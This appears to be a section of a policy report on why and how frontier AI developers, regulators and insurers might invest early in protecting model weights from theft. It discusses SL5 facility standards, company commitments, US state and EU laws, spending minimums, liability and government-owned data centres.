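A developer that approves a security request it had refused earlier can tighten access to its weights within days, even if it only does so the week after a theft. But a building that can keep out a foreign intelligence service takes years to construct, so the developer has to start long before it knows whether it will need one.

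### Defences that take years to build

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of these lead times in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, by 2028 or 2029. They limited their first draft to measures that a company has to plan years ahead. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributing.

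**Buildings.** The draft puts the weights in rooms with shielded walls, because computers leak radio signals, and with interlocking double doors to stop people slipping in behind employees. Builders should install as much of the shielding as possible during construction. All the systems that use a given copy of the weights have to be in one building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing site could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

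Chip designers have to include security features before a chip goes into production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep other software away from the data in their memory. Commercial chip makers don't design for physical attacks. A developer that wants better protection has to persuade chip makers to add it while they are still planning their next products.

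Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state from placing a spy. They think companies may need government help, possibly through classified contracts or a new law.

In the earlier five-year example, a developer that took three years to stop an intruder kept only about 35% of the value of sole control, too little to make waiting worthwhile. A developer that starts a three-year building project after a theft is in the same position. If it had prepared in advance and could switch on the defence within six months, it would keep about 85%.

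The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the SL5 Task Force's target for switching to SL5 as three to six months. It predicts that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. No developer has yet shown that it can switch that fast.

Lead time matters much less against criminals, because a developer can introduce many of the measures that would stop them fairly quickly.

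### Company commitments tied to capability

A developer can promise to protect a model's weights better if tests show that the model is dangerous. A test result can then trigger spending without any theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard works this way.

The company usually runs the tests and judges the results itself. It can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did shortly before it first applied ASL-3, or promise too little from the start. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had made no concrete security commitment even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was describing the companies' 2025 policies, which they may have changed since.

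Tests can also come too late. If a developer's tests give it a year's warning of a dangerous capability and a secure enough building takes three years to construct, the building will be two years late. The developer therefore has to commit to the strongest protection based on a forecast, which managers can dispute more easily than a test result. Nevo suggests building small secure data centres that could also serve as emergency shelters for models whose need for protection becomes clear only after training.

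### Legal duties

Governments can make a company's promises binding. The law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They also can't mislead the public about whether they follow it.

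SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company with a modest framework can comply. It mainly makes it riskier for a company to break its promises or weaken them quietly.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar. In March 2026, lawmakers replaced the original version with the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the published framework must cover the security of weights.

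Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) said the European Commission could start enforcing the rules behind the code on 2 August 2026. Companies that sign the code set a "Security Goal", which determines what protection they need (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). According to ASIS International, they have to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased weights, and arrange regular outside security reviews.

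| Rules | Duty to protect weights | Duty to report a theft | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Set a security goal and meet it | Within 5 days, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | Within 15 days of discovery, if it results in death or injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework | Within 72 hours, if it results in death or injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
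| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework from 2028 | If it counts as a "critical safety incident" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The five-day limit in the table comes from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The reporting duties in California and New York have a large gap. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and kept them secret, the theft might never lead to a provable injury, so the developer might not have to tell either state. Other developers would learn little even from a reported theft, because both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted in July, has no injury condition and counts any unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident.

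New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois has the same limits, which also apply to a company that skips its audit (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and it is far less than a secure building would cost. Bad publicity may worry companies more than the fines. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a team to enforce the state's law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

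The US government could also set security conditions as a customer. NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on the security of AI data centres in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the guidance is voluntary, but that federal contracts often incorporate NIST's publications. However, the draft leaves buildings, supply chains and staff, which have the longest lead times, to a related project. NIST held a workshop in July whose agenda included the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

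According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing standards also don't sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Someone who steals a late checkpoint gets most of the finished model.

### Minimum spending

A government could require companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on security. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) tested this in a simulation of ransomware.

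The simulation starts with 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers, and uses real data to set the size of companies, ransoms and recovery costs. In each round, every company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever it expects to cost least. Each criminal group then picks 100 companies at random and attacks the ones it expects to profit from, if it can afford to. A company that spends 1% of its resources on security each round, about the real-world average, has a 28% chance of stopping an attack.

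When companies were free to choose how much to spend on security, they lost everything in all 100 runs, even though each made the choice that looked best for itself. Most spent nothing at first. Criminals robbed the weakest companies and used the money to attack stronger ones.

A 1% minimum didn't save the companies, though most of their money now went on security instead of ransoms. With a 2% minimum, they could soon stop more than 70% of attacks on average. The criminal groups were still too small to afford attacks on such well-defended targets, so the attacks ended. The companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that companies' main problem is a lack of coordination, since even rational choices by each company ruined them all.

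The 2% rule succeeds partly because of when the simulation stops. The companies have no income, and the simulation ends after 50 rounds without an attack. Paying 2% a round for 50 rounds leaves a company with about 36% of its wealth, but doing so for 700 rounds, roughly as long as the companies lasted under the 1% rule, would leave almost nothing. In another version, where companies' wealth grew by at least 1% a round, they prospered with no minimum and almost no security. So the simulation is better evidence that weak companies can endanger strong ones than that 2% is the right figure.

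A spending rule would affect thefts of weights differently. A state doesn't need the proceeds of one theft to pay for the next, so better security elsewhere won't cut its funding. But if several developers have similar models, a thief needs to steal from only the least protected one, which is a good reason for a common minimum.

An auditor can more easily check how much a company spent on security than whether it spent the money well. In the hospital study by Kwon and Johnson, the benefit of investing early nearly disappeared where the law pressured organisations to invest. A rule that requires a result, such as stopping a certain kind of staged attack, would be harder to satisfy with useless products than a rule that requires spending.

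### Liability and insurance

Liability would make a developer pay for the harm that a theft does to other people. In the ten-year example, with a 10% chance of a real threat and a theft that takes everything, waiting cost the owner 50 on average and defence cost 100. Suppose the theft would also do 600 of damage to others. If the owner had to pay for all of it, waiting would cost 0.1 × (500 + 600) = 110 on average. Defending from the start would then be cheaper, so the threat of a lawsuit would be enough to justify the investment before any theft.

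But the victims would have to find out about the theft and prove that the stolen model had harmed them. If they could do this only 30% of the time, waiting would cost 0.1 × (500 + 0.3 × 600) = 68, and the owner would wait. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, and it would struggle to put a price on harms such as a military advantage for a hostile state.

An insurer could encourage early investment by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. But insurance made little difference in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation. When every company had to buy it, insurers ended up about 10% richer than they started, and the companies still lost everything. When insurers sold it without a profit, more companies bought it, but most of the new buyers would otherwise have done nothing. Insurance left them no better defended, so criminals had just as much reason to attack.

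Real insurers might do more to improve security than the simulated ones, because they can exclude some losses from a policy, an option the simulation leaves out. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have no record of thefts of frontier weights.

### Government warnings and money

An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign state is planning to steal a developer's model weights before the developer notices anything. Nevo proposes regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems, and faster security clearances so that key employees can read them. Nevo also wants US agencies to stage attacks every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't copy.

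Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations.

Agencies may hold back details to protect their sources, and a warning that arrives a few months before an attack is too late to construct a new building. Public money could do more than warnings to get construction started early enough. Nevo suggests that the government should own highly secure data centres and run them together with companies, as it does with some national laboratories. The programme would start with small pilot sites, but in full it would cost tens of billions of dollars.

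### Which mechanisms need somebody to suffer a loss?

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who checks | Does somebody have to suffer a loss first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | A test result or forecast | Mainly the company | No |
| Legally required frameworks | The size of the company and its models | Regulators, and auditors in Illinois | No |
| Incident reports | A discovered incident | Regulators | Usually |
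| Minimum spending | A new budget year | Auditors or regulators | No |
| Liability | The prospect of a lawsuit | Courts | No, but a court can act only after one |
| Insurance | A new or renewed policy | Insurers | In practice, to set prices |
| Threat intelligence | Signs of a planned or attempted attack | Intelligence agencies | No, though past victims are a major source |
| Government-owned data centres | A political decision | The government | No |

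California, New York and Illinois passed their laws without a publicly known theft of frontier weights, so lawmakers don't always wait for a disaster either. But requiring companies to publish a framework costs a government much less than paying for a secure data centre, and it may still take a theft to persuade politicians to spend tens of billions.

### Objections to investing early

Early spending may protect against the wrong attack. Thiergart and colleagues say that the right building rules depend on whether a developer mainly fears weight theft or also fears sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights. They also don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against a state. A developer could therefore spend heavily on a building and then need a different one.

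This is a good reason to begin with pilot sites and measures that hinder many kinds of attack, such as vetting staff. It is a weaker reason to wait for a theft, which would reveal only one way in. A developer that starts late also has less time to correct its mistakes.

Strict isolation would slow research down. Under the SL5 draft, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, because staff would have to test and approve every program first. This would affect some safety research, such as studying how a model works internally. Developers that train a model across several distant sites might have to stop doing so, because they would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

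Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown to research by allowing faster experiments on a separate part of the protected network, away from the weights. Nevo argues that a developer can prepare these defences without switching them on, and preparing them doesn't by itself slow research. But once the developer switches them on, it faces the full slowdown. It also couldn't serve the public from a network with no outside connections, so this design mainly suits models that a company uses only internally.

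Another objection is that fixed rules go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. California requires developers to review their frameworks every year, and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often sets the state of the art as the minimum. These rules can adapt to new attacks, but they leave companies more room to decide what is good enough. Lawmakers could add a few fixed requirements that are unlikely to age quickly, such as reporting every known theft of weights.

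Large companies can also afford these costs more easily than small ones, so California and New York exempt developers below $500 million in revenue from their framework duties. This spares small companies but leaves their weights less protected. California's lawmakers acknowledged that smaller developers' models may also pose catastrophic risks in the future. A percentage rule would scale with a company's size, but the cost of a shielded building doesn't shrink much for a small developer. Several small developers could share a government-owned data centre, though they would then depend on the government for access to their own models.
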